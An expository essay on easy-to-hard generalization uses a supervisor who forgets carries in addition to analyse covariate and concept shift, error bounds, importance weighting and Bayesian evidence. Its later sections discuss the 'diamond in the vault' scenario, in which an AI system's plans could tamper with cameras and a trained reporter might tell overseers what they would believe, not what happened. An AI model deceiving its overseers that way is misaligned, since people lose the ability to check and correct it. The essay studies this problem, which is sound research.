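# Fixed truth and a changing supervisor: what easy training problems teach about hard ones

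## Two rules that label the same problems

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine learning model performs on hard problems after training only on easy ones. A model here is a program, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that developers build by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples. The supervisor is the person, or in some experiments the smaller and weaker model, that supplies those examples and their answers. Supervising primary school arithmetic is easy, but supervising research mathematics or a large piece of software takes rare expertise and a lot of time, and the experts still make mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites physics questions that have objective answers, yet people with a doctorate or studying for one can get them wrong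 as much as 40% of the time.

Developers therefore have a reason to train a model on problems a supervisor can label reliably and then use it on problems the supervisor cannot. Researchers imitate this situation by withholding answers they know. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) does this with MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The researchers provided worked solutions and final answers for problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) include chess puzzles, whose Elo ratings describe how difficult they are for human players. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated up to 1200 (or 900 in a stricter version) and counted puzzles above 2000 as hard.

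### Inputs, labels and labeling functions

An input, x, is a problem given to the model, and a label, y, is the answer attached to it. A labeling function is a rule that assigns a label to every input, including inputs nobody has asked about yet. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a distribution and a labeling function to describe each setting in which someone trains or uses a model. The distribution determines how often each input occurs. Separating it from the labeling function is useful because either can change without the other.

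Easy-to-hard training involves two labeling functions over the same problems. The truth rule, f*, gives each problem its correct answer, whoever is checking. The supervisor's rule, s, gives each problem the label that its supervisor would assign. The easy set consists of the problems on which the supervisor is reliable and which developers may use for training; here f* and s agree. The hard set consists of the problems on which people later use the model and on which the supervisor is not reliable. The distance between the two rules on the hard set is the disagreement rate:

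δ = Pr[ s(x) ≠ f*(x) ], for x drawn from the hard set.

Ben-David and colleagues compare rules in the same way, by the probability that two of them differ on an input from a given distribution. If δ is 0.3, the supervisor mislabels three in ten hard problems. If δ is 0, the supervisor was reliable on the hard set after all. δ measures only whether two answers differ, not how far apart they are. It also depends on the supervisor. With a better checker, some problems move from the hard set to the easy set and δ may fall, but f* does not change.

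### What difficulty changes

Two clauses are enough to define addition on the whole numbers. Adding zero to a number leaves it as it is, and adding the successor of b to a gives the successor of a + b. The answer to 2 + 2 follows from these clauses, and so does the sum of two numbers with a thousand digits each. Neither clause mentions a person. A harder sum is harder for the checker, who has more to keep in mind and more chances to go wrong, but what makes its answer correct is unchanged. The same goes for proofs. Each line follows from earlier lines by the stated rules of inference or it does not, whether the proof has three lines or three hundred pages. A well-specified program either gives the required output on every permitted input or fails on some. (How far real mathematics and real code live up to this is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

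Hase and colleagues define easy and hard problems by people's ability to label them correctly. On their list, a problem may be hard because only specialists can solve it, because people take longer to solve it or feel less sure of their solution, or because the reliable method experts know takes a lot of effort. People with similar expertise may even disagree about the answer "while agreeing that there is an objective solution". All of these describe the people working on the problem. Some of the measures they go on to use, such as the number of reasoning steps, describe the problem itself, but the same standard of correctness applies however many steps there are. In a contest for the funniest caption, by contrast, changing the judges may well change which caption ought to win, and there is probably no f* apart from the judges.

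### A supervisor who forgets the carry

Suppose a supervisor adds column by column, writes down the last digit of each column's total and forgets every carry. For 23 + 45, 3 + 5 is 8 and 2 + 4 is 6, so the label is 68, which is correct. For 27 + 45, the units add up to 12. The supervisor writes 2, forgets to carry the 1 to the tens, adds 2 + 4 and gets 62 instead of the correct answer, 72.

| Sum | Truth rule f* | Supervisor's rule s | Set |
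|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 68 | 68 | easy |
| 27 + 45 | 72 | 62 | hard |
| 62 + 51 | 113 | 13 | hard |
| 2318 + 4521 | 6839 | 6839 | easy |
| 2318 + 4527 | 6845 | 6835 | hard |

Suppose each digit in a four-digit sum is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9, so leading zeros can occur. Each column then contains one of 100 equally likely pairs of digits, and 55 of those pairs total 9 or less: ten when the upper digit is 0, nine when it is 1, and so on down to one when it is 9. A column therefore needs no carry with probability 0.55, and all four columns need none with probability 0.55⁴, or about 9%. These sums are the easy set, and the other 91% are the hard set. Easy sums get scarcer as the numbers get longer, falling from about 30% of two-digit sums to about 0.25% of ten-digit sums.

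The rules agree on every easy sum and disagree on every hard one, so δ = 1. Each forgotten carry lowers the answer by ten times its column's place value, which is 10 for a carry out of the units and 100 for a carry out of the tens. These losses can't cancel one another, so a single forgotten carry makes the label wrong. This result depends on the supervisor also dropping the carry out of the leftmost column, as in 62 + 51. A supervisor who wrote that column's total in full would label about 8% of the hard set correctly, and δ would be about 0.92.

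The forgotten carry is an idealized version of a mistake that pupils make in classrooms. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during addition, cites earlier experiments in which people took longer and made more errors when a column added up to ten or more. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* cites later reports of the same effect in children, adolescents, younger adults and older adults, and attributes it to a heavier load on working memory. In *Error patterns in Portuguese students' addition and subtraction calculation tasks*, Watson, Lopes and colleagues (2018) classified the 424 addition errors they found in tests by 697 primary school pupils. Failures to regroup, the textbook name for missed carries, accounted for 74 of them (17.5%), second only to plain miscalculation.

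### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

Statisticians have names for the ways in which the data at the time of use can differ from the data at the time of training. The names rest on two quantities: P(x), the share of inputs that are x, and P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. (With a fixed rule such as addition, P(y | x) is 1 for the rule's answer and 0 for any other.)

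Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation from input to label stays the same:

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), but P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x).

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

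Concept shift is a change in the relation from input to label itself:

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_use(y | x).

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review, so the same words need opposite labels. They call this "label shift", a term that many other writers use for a change in the proportions of the labels. They reserve it for cases where the mix of inputs stays the same, and use "full shift" when both the mix of inputs and the correct labels for given inputs change.

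The inputs alone do not show which kind of shift has taken place. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted to a new user, whose messages have a different mix of topics and senders. If the user agrees with the group about what counts as spam, this is covariate shift. If the user wants newsletters that the group marked as spam, there is concept shift as well. In the case of the sums, the move from the easy set to the hard set is covariate shift with respect to f*. For the supervisor it amounts to concept shift, because the supervisor's labels match the truth on the easy set but depart from it on the hard set. The next section makes this comparison formally. It needs some care because the easy and hard sets have no sums in common, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition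 of concept shift breaks down when the inputs do not overlap.

### Systematic errors and slips

A supervisor who never carries differs from one who usually carries but sometimes forgets. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces them. They studied a large collection of subtraction tests, analysed with the help of two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, and found that the faulty procedures were nearly always small variations on the correct one, which they called bugs. Someone who knows a pupil's bug can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. The rule of never carrying allows such predictions, since it gives 573 for 347 + 236 instead of 583. In *Tracing Systematic Errors to Personalize Recommendations in Single Digit Multiplication and Beyond*, Savi, Deonovic and colleagues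 (2021) borrow a phrase for such pupils, who are "correctly following incorrect rules". A slip, by contrast, is an action the person did not intend, such as writing 6 for 7 in a moment of inattention.

One wrong answer is rarely enough to tell which of the two has occurred. Savi and colleagues give the example 9 × 9 = 18. The pupil may have added instead of multiplying, worked out 81 and reversed its digits, recalled the answer to 2 × 9, or made a slip. For this reason, Brown and VanLehn would say that a pupil had a bug only if it accounted for the pupil's answers on an entire test. By that standard, the supervisor in the example belongs to a minority. Watson and colleagues counted errors rather than pupils with a consistent habit, but they cite a two-year study from the 1970s in which Cox found that only 5 to 6% of pupils made systematic errors in addition.

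The difference matters for training because repeated labeling removes slips but not systematic errors. If a careful but fallible supervisor labels 27 + 45 a hundred times, 97 of the labels might be 72 and the other three wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The supervisor who never carries answers 62 every time, and more of these labels only make the wrong answer look better established. The rule s therefore includes the supervisor's systematic errors but not slips, which are stray departures from s. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes labels that are good on easy examples and poor on hard ones as a natural type of systematic error, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) warns that language models can learn to mimic the mistakes in human demonstrations.

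### Which rule does the model carry over?

Researchers disagree about how a model trained only on carry-free sums will answer 27 + 45. Hase and colleagues offer a hopeful view. When they trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, the easy data usually brought 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data would have brought. They suggest that training on easy problems elicits knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the problem, rather than teaching it something new. If they are right, the model should answer 72. The opposing worry is that a capable model can also learn the supervisor's rule, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* names the imitation of systematic errors as one reason training under a weak supervisor may fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises a related problem with a model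 that predicts what cameras will show. The model may in some sense "know" that someone has tampered with the cameras, but it is difficult to train it to report this to people who see only the footage. Newer results make a simple version of the hopeful view harder to defend. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built less convenient datasets on which none of the techniques they tried worked reliably. But poor accuracy on hard problems is not enough to show that a model follows s, since a model that answers 71 follows neither rule. Evidence of imitation would be wrong answers that match the supervisor's,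 such as 62 here and 573 for 347 + 236.

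## How one move from easy to hard is two kinds of shift

Moving from easy to hard problems changes the distribution of problems in only one way. But the labels can come from either the truth rule or the supervisor's rule, so the kind of shift depends on which rule supplies the labels for the easy problems and which supplies them for the hard ones.

| Comparison | Labels on the easy set | Labels on the hard set | Kind of shift |
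|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with truth | f* | f* | covariate shift |
| Truth with supervisor | f*, which equals s there | s | concept shift of size δ, on top of the change in inputs |
| Supervisor with supervisor | s | s | covariate shift, by the letter |

Two-digit sums are enough to show the difference. In sums whose tens digits total 9 or less, the forgotten-carry supervisor can differ from correct addition only when the units digits produce a carry. Of these 5,500 sums, 3,025 need no carry and are easy, and 2,475 need one and are hard.

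Comparing the true answers to the easy and hard problems is straightforward, since both sets follow the same rules of addition. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) gives a causal reading of covariate shift that fits this case. In its example, each hospital's stains and lighting alter the image of a cell, but whether the cell is cancerous does not depend on the hospital.

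Comparing the supervisor with the supervisor gives the same verdict, which is less intuitive. Adding without carrying is a single procedure, and it produces both the correct labels and the incorrect ones. Nothing about the supervisor changes between the two sets. As long as s is one function of the whole problem, P(y | x) stays the same and only the inputs shift. (This would fail if the supervisor passed the hard problems to an assistant with different habits.)

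So "concept shift for the supervisor" must mean that the relation between the labels and the truth changes, even though the supervisor keeps labeling in the same way. One way to make this exact is to treat the supervisor's label as evidence for inferring the correct answer. The supervisor labels both 21 + 41 and 27 + 45 as 62, which is correct for the first sum but 10 too low for the second. Throughout this family of sums, the correct answer equals the label on every easy problem and the label plus 10 on every hard one. Someone who saw only the labels would therefore need to know whether a problem was easy or hard to infer its correct answer.

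*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) notes that some writers use "concept shift" for any change in distribution. The paper uses the term in the narrower sense, as the table does.

### An error bound with two labeling rules

The name matters mainly because learning theory attaches guarantees to it. In domain adaptation, the study of models trained in one setting and used in another, the guarantee is usually an upper bound on the model's error in the second setting. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved such a bound that allows the two settings to have different labeling rules, so it suits a model that learns from s and has to match f*.

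Their theorem covers yes/no labels, so let the question about each sum be whether the tens digit of its answer is odd. A carry raises that digit by one (or turns a 9 into a 0) and so always flips the correct reply. The two rules therefore agree on every easy sum and disagree on every hard one, and δ = 1. A hypothesis, h, is any rule that a model might end up with, and the hypothesis class is the collection of rules the model is able to express. Let err_easy(h) be the share of easy problems on which h departs from the supervisor's label, and err_hard(h) the share of hard problems on which it departs from the truth. The bound is then

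err_hard(h) ≤ err_easy(h) + d + min{ Pr_easy[s ≠ f*], Pr_hard[s ≠ f*] }.

The quantity d measures how different the two sets of inputs are, relative to the hypothesis class. For any two hypotheses, we can compare how often they give different answers in the easy set and in the hard set, and d is the largest gap over all pairs. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labeling rules, computed on whichever set gives the smaller average. Under covariate shift this term is zero. Zhao and colleagues interpret the bound as a sufficient condition for success, which is that the model fits its training labels and that both the inputs and the labeling rules are similar across the two sets.

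The term that should measure concept shift is also 0 here. The supervisor is right on every easy problem, so Pr_easy[s ≠ f*] = 0, and the minimum is 0 however often s and f* disagree on the hard set.

The disagreement reappears in d. Suppose the class contains both f* and s. The problems on which these two hypotheses differ make up none of the easy set and a share δ of the hard set, so

d ≥ | Pr_easy[s ≠ f*] − Pr_hard[s ≠ f*] | = | 0 − δ | = δ.

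The right-hand side of the bound is therefore at least err_easy(h) + δ. For the forgotten-carry supervisor, that is at least 1. Every model's error rate is at most 1, so the bound gives no information about how often this model will be wrong on hard problems.

A sharper proof would not remove the problem, because f* and s both have zero error on the easy set, while on the hard set f* has zero error and s has error δ. Any bound that depends on a hypothesis only through its easy error must have the same value for both, and that value must be at least δ to hold for s. Zhao and colleagues compare their result with an older bound whose last term is the lowest combined error that any one hypothesis achieves on the two sets. That term is also 0 here, because f* makes no mistakes on either set.

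The proof shows where a better guarantee could come from. It takes two steps:

Pr_hard[h ≠ f*] ≤ Pr_easy[h ≠ f*] + d

Pr_easy[h ≠ f*] ≤ Pr_easy[h ≠ s] + Pr_easy[s ≠ f*]

The upper line applies the definition of d to the pair h and f*. The lower line is the triangle inequality, since wherever h differs from f*, either h differs from s or s differs from f*. Combining them gives the version of the bound whose last term is 0. But the upper line is valid only if f* belongs to the class, because d ranges over pairs of members. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class of functions, but the forgotten-carry supervisor gives a counterexample. Suppose the class contains only s. Then no two members differ, so d = 0. The easy error of s and the last term are also 0, so the bound implies that the hard error of s is 0, when it is actually δ.

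The bound is useful only if the class contains f* and excludes s and every other rule that matches the truth on easy problems but not on hard ones. A model large enough to express addition can presumably also express addition without carrying. For such a model, the guarantee would have to come from a reason to expect training to favor the correct rule, rather than from limits on what the model can express.

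### What the easy labels leave undefined

Two rows of the table describe the same data. The true labels f* and the supervisor's labels s are identical on the easy problems, and in both rows the supervisor labels the hard set. The move from easy to hard is concept shift if we treat the easy labels as coming from f*, and covariate shift if we treat them as coming from s. No one could tell from the two datasets which description is right, because the descriptions differ only in how they extend the easy labels to problems outside the easy set.

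In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia trace this ambiguity to the definition of conditional probability. A distribution determines P(y | x) only on its support, the set of inputs it can produce. Elsewhere, P(y | x) can take any value without contradicting the data. So if the setting of use includes inputs outside the training support, the average difference between the training relation and the relation in use depends on an arbitrary choice.

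An example from Zhao and colleagues, built for another purpose, illustrates this. The training inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, labeled 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. The inputs in use are numbers between 1 and 2, labeled 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. If the training rule still labels everything above −1/2 as 1, it disagrees with the rule in use on half of the new inputs, and the last term of the bound is 1/2. But the rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" fits both sets perfectly, and if we take it as the labeling rule for both, the term is 0, even though the data are the same.

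This objection does not apply to the disagreement rate δ, because δ involves no extrapolation from the easy labels. The supervisor can label hard problems on request, and the rules of addition fix their correct answers, so both functions have definite values on the hard set. The objection also does not apply to the reading of concept shift that treats the supervisor's label as evidence for the truth, since labels such as 62 appear in both sets. Only the distance between the truth on hard problems and "the relation that the easy labels express" is undefined, because the easy labels express more than one relation.

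Chen and Xia argue that this makes bounds of the older kind loose and impossible to estimate from samples. To compare their own bound with the one by Zhao and colleagues, they had to use an artificial task, where they had written both labeling functions themselves and could evaluate each one outside its own support.

Their replacement uses optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Imagine the easy problems as piles of sand that someone has to move until they form the distribution of hard problems. The cheapest plan pairs each easy problem, x, with one or more hard problems, x′, preferably nearby ones. Chen and Xia add a small penalty that spreads the pairs out and ensures that there is only one best plan. They then measure covariate shift by the cost of the plan and concept shift by the average distance between the labels of paired problems.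 With fixed labeling rules this is

concept shift = average of | easy label of x − hard label of x′ | over the pairs (x, x′) in the plan.

Every label in this formula belongs to a problem that can occur in that label's own setting, so we no longer need to make the arbitrary choice. If the two distributions are the same and the penalty is zero, each problem pairs with itself and the formula gives the ordinary disagreement between the two rules.

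The new measure does not always match the old terms, however. In the family of two-digit sums, suppose the distance between two sums is the total change in their four digits. The tens digits have the same distribution in both sets, so with the penalty at zero, the plan with the smallest total distance changes only the units. It matches sums like 23 + 45 with ones like 27 + 45. Under f*, the tens digit of the answer is even in one sum and odd in the other, and its parity differs in every other pair too. The truth therefore has a concept shift of 1, the largest possible, when compared with itself, while the supervisor has a concept shift of 0 because it ignores the units when computing the tens digit.

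This result is mathematically correct. The measure records whether neighboring problems have similar labels, and closeness in digits poorly predicts whether a carry occurs. A score above zero therefore doesn't prove that the rule has changed, because a fixed rule also produces one whenever it gives different answers to the problems that the plan has paired.

Chen and Xia also prove that the error in use is at most the training error, plus a multiple of their covariate shift, plus a multiple of their concept shift. The multiples depend on how sharply the loss and the model's output can change. With the ordinary yes/no error, the concept-shift term for f* is 1, so this bound is also empty for the forgotten carry. It would not guarantee that a model copies the supervisor either. The two units digits total 6 on average in the easy set and about 12.7 in the hard set, so the plan has to move each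 problem by at least 6.7 digit steps on average. Any yes/no rule that gives more than one reply must switch replies between two neighboring sums somewhere, which makes the covariate-shift term at least 6.7, while the largest possible error is 1.

The bound works better on data where nearby inputs tend to have similar labels. In a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes, Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 enzyme families and estimated the bound for each of 120 others. The estimates were mostly a little above the true errors, and they concluded that a large concept shift between families explained why so many contestants had failed. On a harder image task, the bound was much looser but still followed the trend of the error. Estimating the bound requires labeled samples from the setting of use as well as from training. A researcher who has withheld the correct answers to hard problems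 can supply these samples, but developers who lack a reliable supervisor cannot.

### Why reweighting does not help

The usual remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If some kind of input is three times as common in use as in training, each training example of that kind counts three times. In general each example receives the weight P_use(x) / P_train(x), and the average weighted loss over the training distribution is

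Σ P_train(x) · [P_use(x) / P_train(x)] · loss(x) = Σ P_use(x) · loss(x).

The right-hand side is the average loss in use, which the developer wants to minimize. But the cancellation works only for inputs with P_train(x) > 0. So training must be able to produce every input that can occur in use, a condition Liu and Ziebart (2017) state in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*.

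Easy-to-hard training violates this condition. If people use the model only on hard problems, then P_use(x) = 0 for every easy problem, so each training example receives weight zero. The hard problems contribute nothing either, because the training set has none. The weighted loss is therefore 0 for correct addition, for addition without carrying, and for a rule that outputs "odd" for every problem. If people use the model on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the easy examples get positive weights, but the weighted loss still leaves out all the hard problems.

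A little overlap satisfies the condition but doesn't solve the practical problem. Suppose one training example in a thousand is a hard sum with a correct label, and the model will be used only on hard sums. Each hard example then has a weight of 1,000 and each easy example has a weight of 0, so in a training set of 2,000 sums, only about two examples affect what the model learns. Liu and Ziebart describe this as the typical failure of importance weighting, in which a few examples with very large weights dominate and the predictions vary wildly from one training sample to the next.

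More hard examples would eliminate the variance, but if the supervisor labels them, weighting steers the model toward 62. Importance weighting corrects the mix of problems but leaves the labels unchanged. With enough of these examples, the model would match s on the hard set. The method would then have succeeded by its own standard, because moving from the supervisor's labels on easy problems to its labels on hard ones is also covariate shift.

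Liu and Ziebart take a more cautious approach, choosing the predictor that does best against the worst set of labels consistent with the statistics of the training data. In the strictest version of their method, the evidence behind each prediction scales with P_train(x) / P_use(x), so confidence falls where training examples are scarce. On the hard set this ratio is 0, so the predictor gives "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each. This fairly summarizes what the easy labels alone establish about the hard ones, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the answer. Liu and Ziebart call such predictions too conservative, and they let the analyst specify which groups of input features have a relation to the label that carries over to new inputs. Other theorists assume a structured link between the two labeling relations, as a later section describes. In either case, the prediction on hard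 problems depends on the added assumption.

### How the type of shift depends on the representation

The choice of features can even reverse the classification. A representation, r, is whatever version of the problem the labeling relation refers to: all the digits of a sum, some of them, or a list of numbers inside a neural network. Within either set of problems, the relation between representation and label is

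P(y | r, set) = Σ P(y | x) · P(x | r, set), summing over all problems x that share the representation r.

The factor P(y | x) is the same in both sets for a fixed rule. But if r omits something, the full problems that share the same r can differ between the sets. P(x | r, set) then changes, and P(y | r, set) may change too, so covariate shift on the full problem can become concept shift on part of it.

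Let r consist of only the two tens digits, and let the label be the tens digit of the answer.

| Tens digits | True tens digit, easy | True tens digit, hard | Supervisor's tens digit, easy | Supervisor's tens digit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 and 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Between easy and hard sums, the supervisor's digit stays the same but the true digit always changes, because every hard sum in this family has a carry out of the units and no easy sum does. The mix of tens digits is the same in both sets, so someone who sees only those digits faces no covariate shift. For that person, the move from easy to hard is pure concept shift if the labels are the true digits, and no shift if they are the supervisor's.

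The bound by Zhao and colleagues shows the same reversal. Its terms below are for the yes/no question about the tens digit and a model that has learned the supervisor's rule.

| Representation | Easy error | Input divergence d | Disagreement between rules | Bound on hard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four digits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens digits only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total stays at 1, and the disagreement moves from the inputs column to the rules column. Choosing one description over the other doesn't make the hard problems any safer.

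This matters for a family of methods that try to remove covariate shift by training a network whose internal representation looks the same in both settings. The tens digits alone look the same in the easy and hard sets and allow zero error on the easy labels, yet a model that relies on them gets every hard question wrong. Zhao and colleagues show the same problem with their number-line example. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the inputs in use places both between 0 and 1. One rule could label all the original numbers correctly. After the change, training inputs are labeled 1 in the upper half of that range, while inputs in use are labeled 1 in the lower half. Any rule's error rates in the two settings therefore add up to exactly 1, so lowering the training error raises the error in use by the same amount.

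Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this in digit-recognition experiments across three collections of images, using a method that makes the internal representations of two collections more similar. Accuracy on the new collection rose within ten rounds of training, then slowly declined while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. They attribute the decline to the collections containing different proportions of each digit. This mechanism differs from a forgotten carry, but it is also a reason not to treat similar representations as evidence of similar labels.

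More easy data can make a model worse on hard questions when the model relies on the wrong representation. With no training data, a model that sees only the tens digits can get half of the hard yes/no questions right by guessing at random. With plenty of easy data, it learns the supervisor's reply and gets none of them right. Nguyen and colleagues derived the general condition for when more data hurts in ridge regression, a method that fits a linear formula while discouraging large coefficients. Let κ be the length of the coefficient vector in use relative to its length in training, and θ the angle between the two vectors. If all features vary equally and independently, and the penalty is the best one for the training setting, the error is proportional to κ² with no data and to 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² with unlimited data. More data therefore helps when κ cos θ is above 1/2 and hurts when it is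 below. For vectors of equal length, the turning point is an angle of 60 degrees.

A model that receives the whole sum can use all of it, whereas the model in the example is limited to the tens digits. With one more feature, whether the units produce a carry, a single rule is again correct for every problem: add the tens digits and the carry. But the carry is 0 in every easy problem, so a rule that ignores it produces the same labels on those problems.

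## Why easy data cannot tell the two rules apart

No number of carry-free sums can show which of the two rules lies behind their labels, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Equal evidence for both rules

Let D be a set of n easy problems, x₁ to xₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of seeing this data if that rule lies behind the labels. Supervisors make slips, so let q(y | a) be the probability that the label is y when the rule's answer is a. For any rule h,

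Pr(D | h) = Pr(x₁) · q(y₁ | h(x₁)) × … × Pr(xₙ) · q(yₙ | h(xₙ)).

The rule enters this product only through its answers to the n problems. On easy problems s and f* give the same answers, so every factor is the same for both, and Pr(D | s) = Pr(D | f*). Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(s | D) / Pr(f* | D) = [Pr(s) / Pr(f*)] × [Pr(D | s) / Pr(D | f*)] = Pr(s) / Pr(f*).

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the relative plausibility of the two rules after seeing the data, and the right-hand side is the prior odds, their relative plausibility beforehand. The two are equal no matter how many examples the data contains.

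Easy labels can still teach a learner a lot by ruling out other rules, but they don't change how probable f* and s are relative to each other. Suppose a learner starts by giving f* a probability of 2% and s a probability of 8%, and spreads the other 90% over rules that get some easy sums wrong, such as subtraction. Once the data eliminate those rules, f* rises to 20% and s to 80%, so s is still four times as probable as f*. Many other rules can also fit the easy labels. The family of two-digit sums in the previous section has 2,475 hard members, and a yes/no rule can answer each of them either way, so 2²⁴⁷⁵ rules fit all the easy labels.

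Most training programs adjust a model to lower its loss, a penalty that depends on the model's answers and the labels, rather than computing posterior odds. The same argument applies, because two models that give the same answers to the same problems have the same loss. The usual safeguard is to test the model on problems held out of training. Held-out easy sums can expose a model that has only memorized its training examples, but they cannot distinguish a model that omits carries from one that adds correctly, because both score 100%.

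The proof assumes that the choice of problems does not depend on which rule produced the labels. A learner who knew why the developers had left out every sum with a carry could take the omission as a hint that nobody trusted the labels for those sums. But that hint would come from knowledge of the developers, not from the labels.

### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, an ARC report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave an early full statement of this argument in the literature on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might swap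 the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

To forecast such footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. ARC therefore proposes adding a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can answer these questions reliably when a weak AI system operates the vault and everything it does is easy to understand, but not when the plans are complicated. The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on the easy cases and hope that it stays accurate on the others.

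Two reporters, a direct translator and a human simulator, would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep a record of what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. Converting the record into one of those three answers is a simple calculation. The human simulator does not use the record. It predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage. If the diamond has been stolen but the footage shows it in place, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. But training contains no footage that would fool the people who write the labels, so the two reporters have identical loss. ARC writes, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would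 find" (gradient descent is the standard procedure for lowering the loss in small steps).

The human simulator is the same rule as s. The direct translator differs slightly from f*, because it can only report what the predictor has inferred. If a trick also misleads the predictor, the translator's answer is wrong too.

The argument shows that training could produce the simulator, not that it will, and ARC claims no more than that. ARC even finds it plausible at first sight that the reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already modeled the scene. But ARC wants a strategy that works in the worst case, so it rejects any strategy for which it can describe a possible failure, however unlikely. A tie in the loss is enough to make such a failure possible. Predicting what training will actually produce also requires knowing what breaks the tie.

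### What ten mistakes do

So far, on easy problems, the supervisor has made no mistakes that s would predict. Real training sets are rarely that clean. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 sums with yes/no labels, believing they are all easy, but ten of them need a carry. The supervisor forgets the carry, as usual, so those ten labels are wrong. Suppose also that the learner allows for random noise by assuming each label has a 99% chance of matching the rule behind it and a 1% chance of being flipped.

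| Label | Probability under s | Probability under f* | Effect on the odds of s against f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules predict it | 0.99 | 0.99 | none |
| Neither rule predicts it | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |
| Only s predicts it | 0.99 | 0.01 | multiplied by 99 |
| Only f* predicts it | 0.01 | 0.99 | divided by 99 |

The 990 correct labels don't change the odds between the two rules. Each of the ten mistakes multiplies the odds in favor of the supervisor's rule by 99, so together they multiply them by 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. A learner that started with no preference would now be almost certain of the supervisor's rule, even though the truth rule explains 99% of the labels.

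ARC remarks that if the human ever makes a mistake, the learning process will favor the human simulator, which copies the mistake. The table shows that this holds only for mistakes that follow from the supervisor's rule. If the supervisor slips on 23 + 45, neither rule predicts the resulting label, so even a hundred such slips in the training set would not change the odds between the two rules.

More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 10,000 sums and the same share of mistakes, the factor is 99¹⁰⁰. On held-out problems from the same source, the supervisor's rule now scores 100% and correct addition scores 99%, so a developer who keeps the model with the best score will keep the one that forgets carries.

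Corrections shift the odds just as strongly in the other direction. If someone checks the ten disputed labels and corrects six, four labels favor s and six favor f*, so the odds become 99² = 9,801 to 1 in favor of the truth.

These figures depend on the noise level. For a learner that assumes 10% noise, each mistake is only nine times as likely under s as under f*, and ten mistakes multiply the odds in favor of s by about 3.5 billion. A learner that assumes no noise rejects f* after a single mistake. The calculation also compares only two rules. A large network could learn a third, correct addition plus a list of ten exceptions, which fits all 1,000 labels and still answers nearly every hard problem correctly. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items out of 1,000, so specifying the exceptions takes about 78 bits of information. Whether a learner adopts this rule despite the extra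 information it requires depends on the learner's prior.

### What simplicity favors

A learner's prior is its preference among rules before it sees any data. A neural network's prior is implicit in its design, starting values and training procedure, which together make some rules easier to reach than others. In a language model, everything learned earlier has the same effect.

Learners may prefer simple rules. If each additional bit in a rule's shortest description halves its prior probability, the factor of 9 × 10¹⁹ from the ten mistakes corresponds to about 66 bits, or roughly eight characters of text. The truth rule would win despite the mistakes if its description were at least 67 bits shorter than the supervisor's. That is a small difference for rules that are at all complex, so under such a prior, the relative simplicity of the two rules, which may favor either one, can easily outweigh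 a handful of mistakes.

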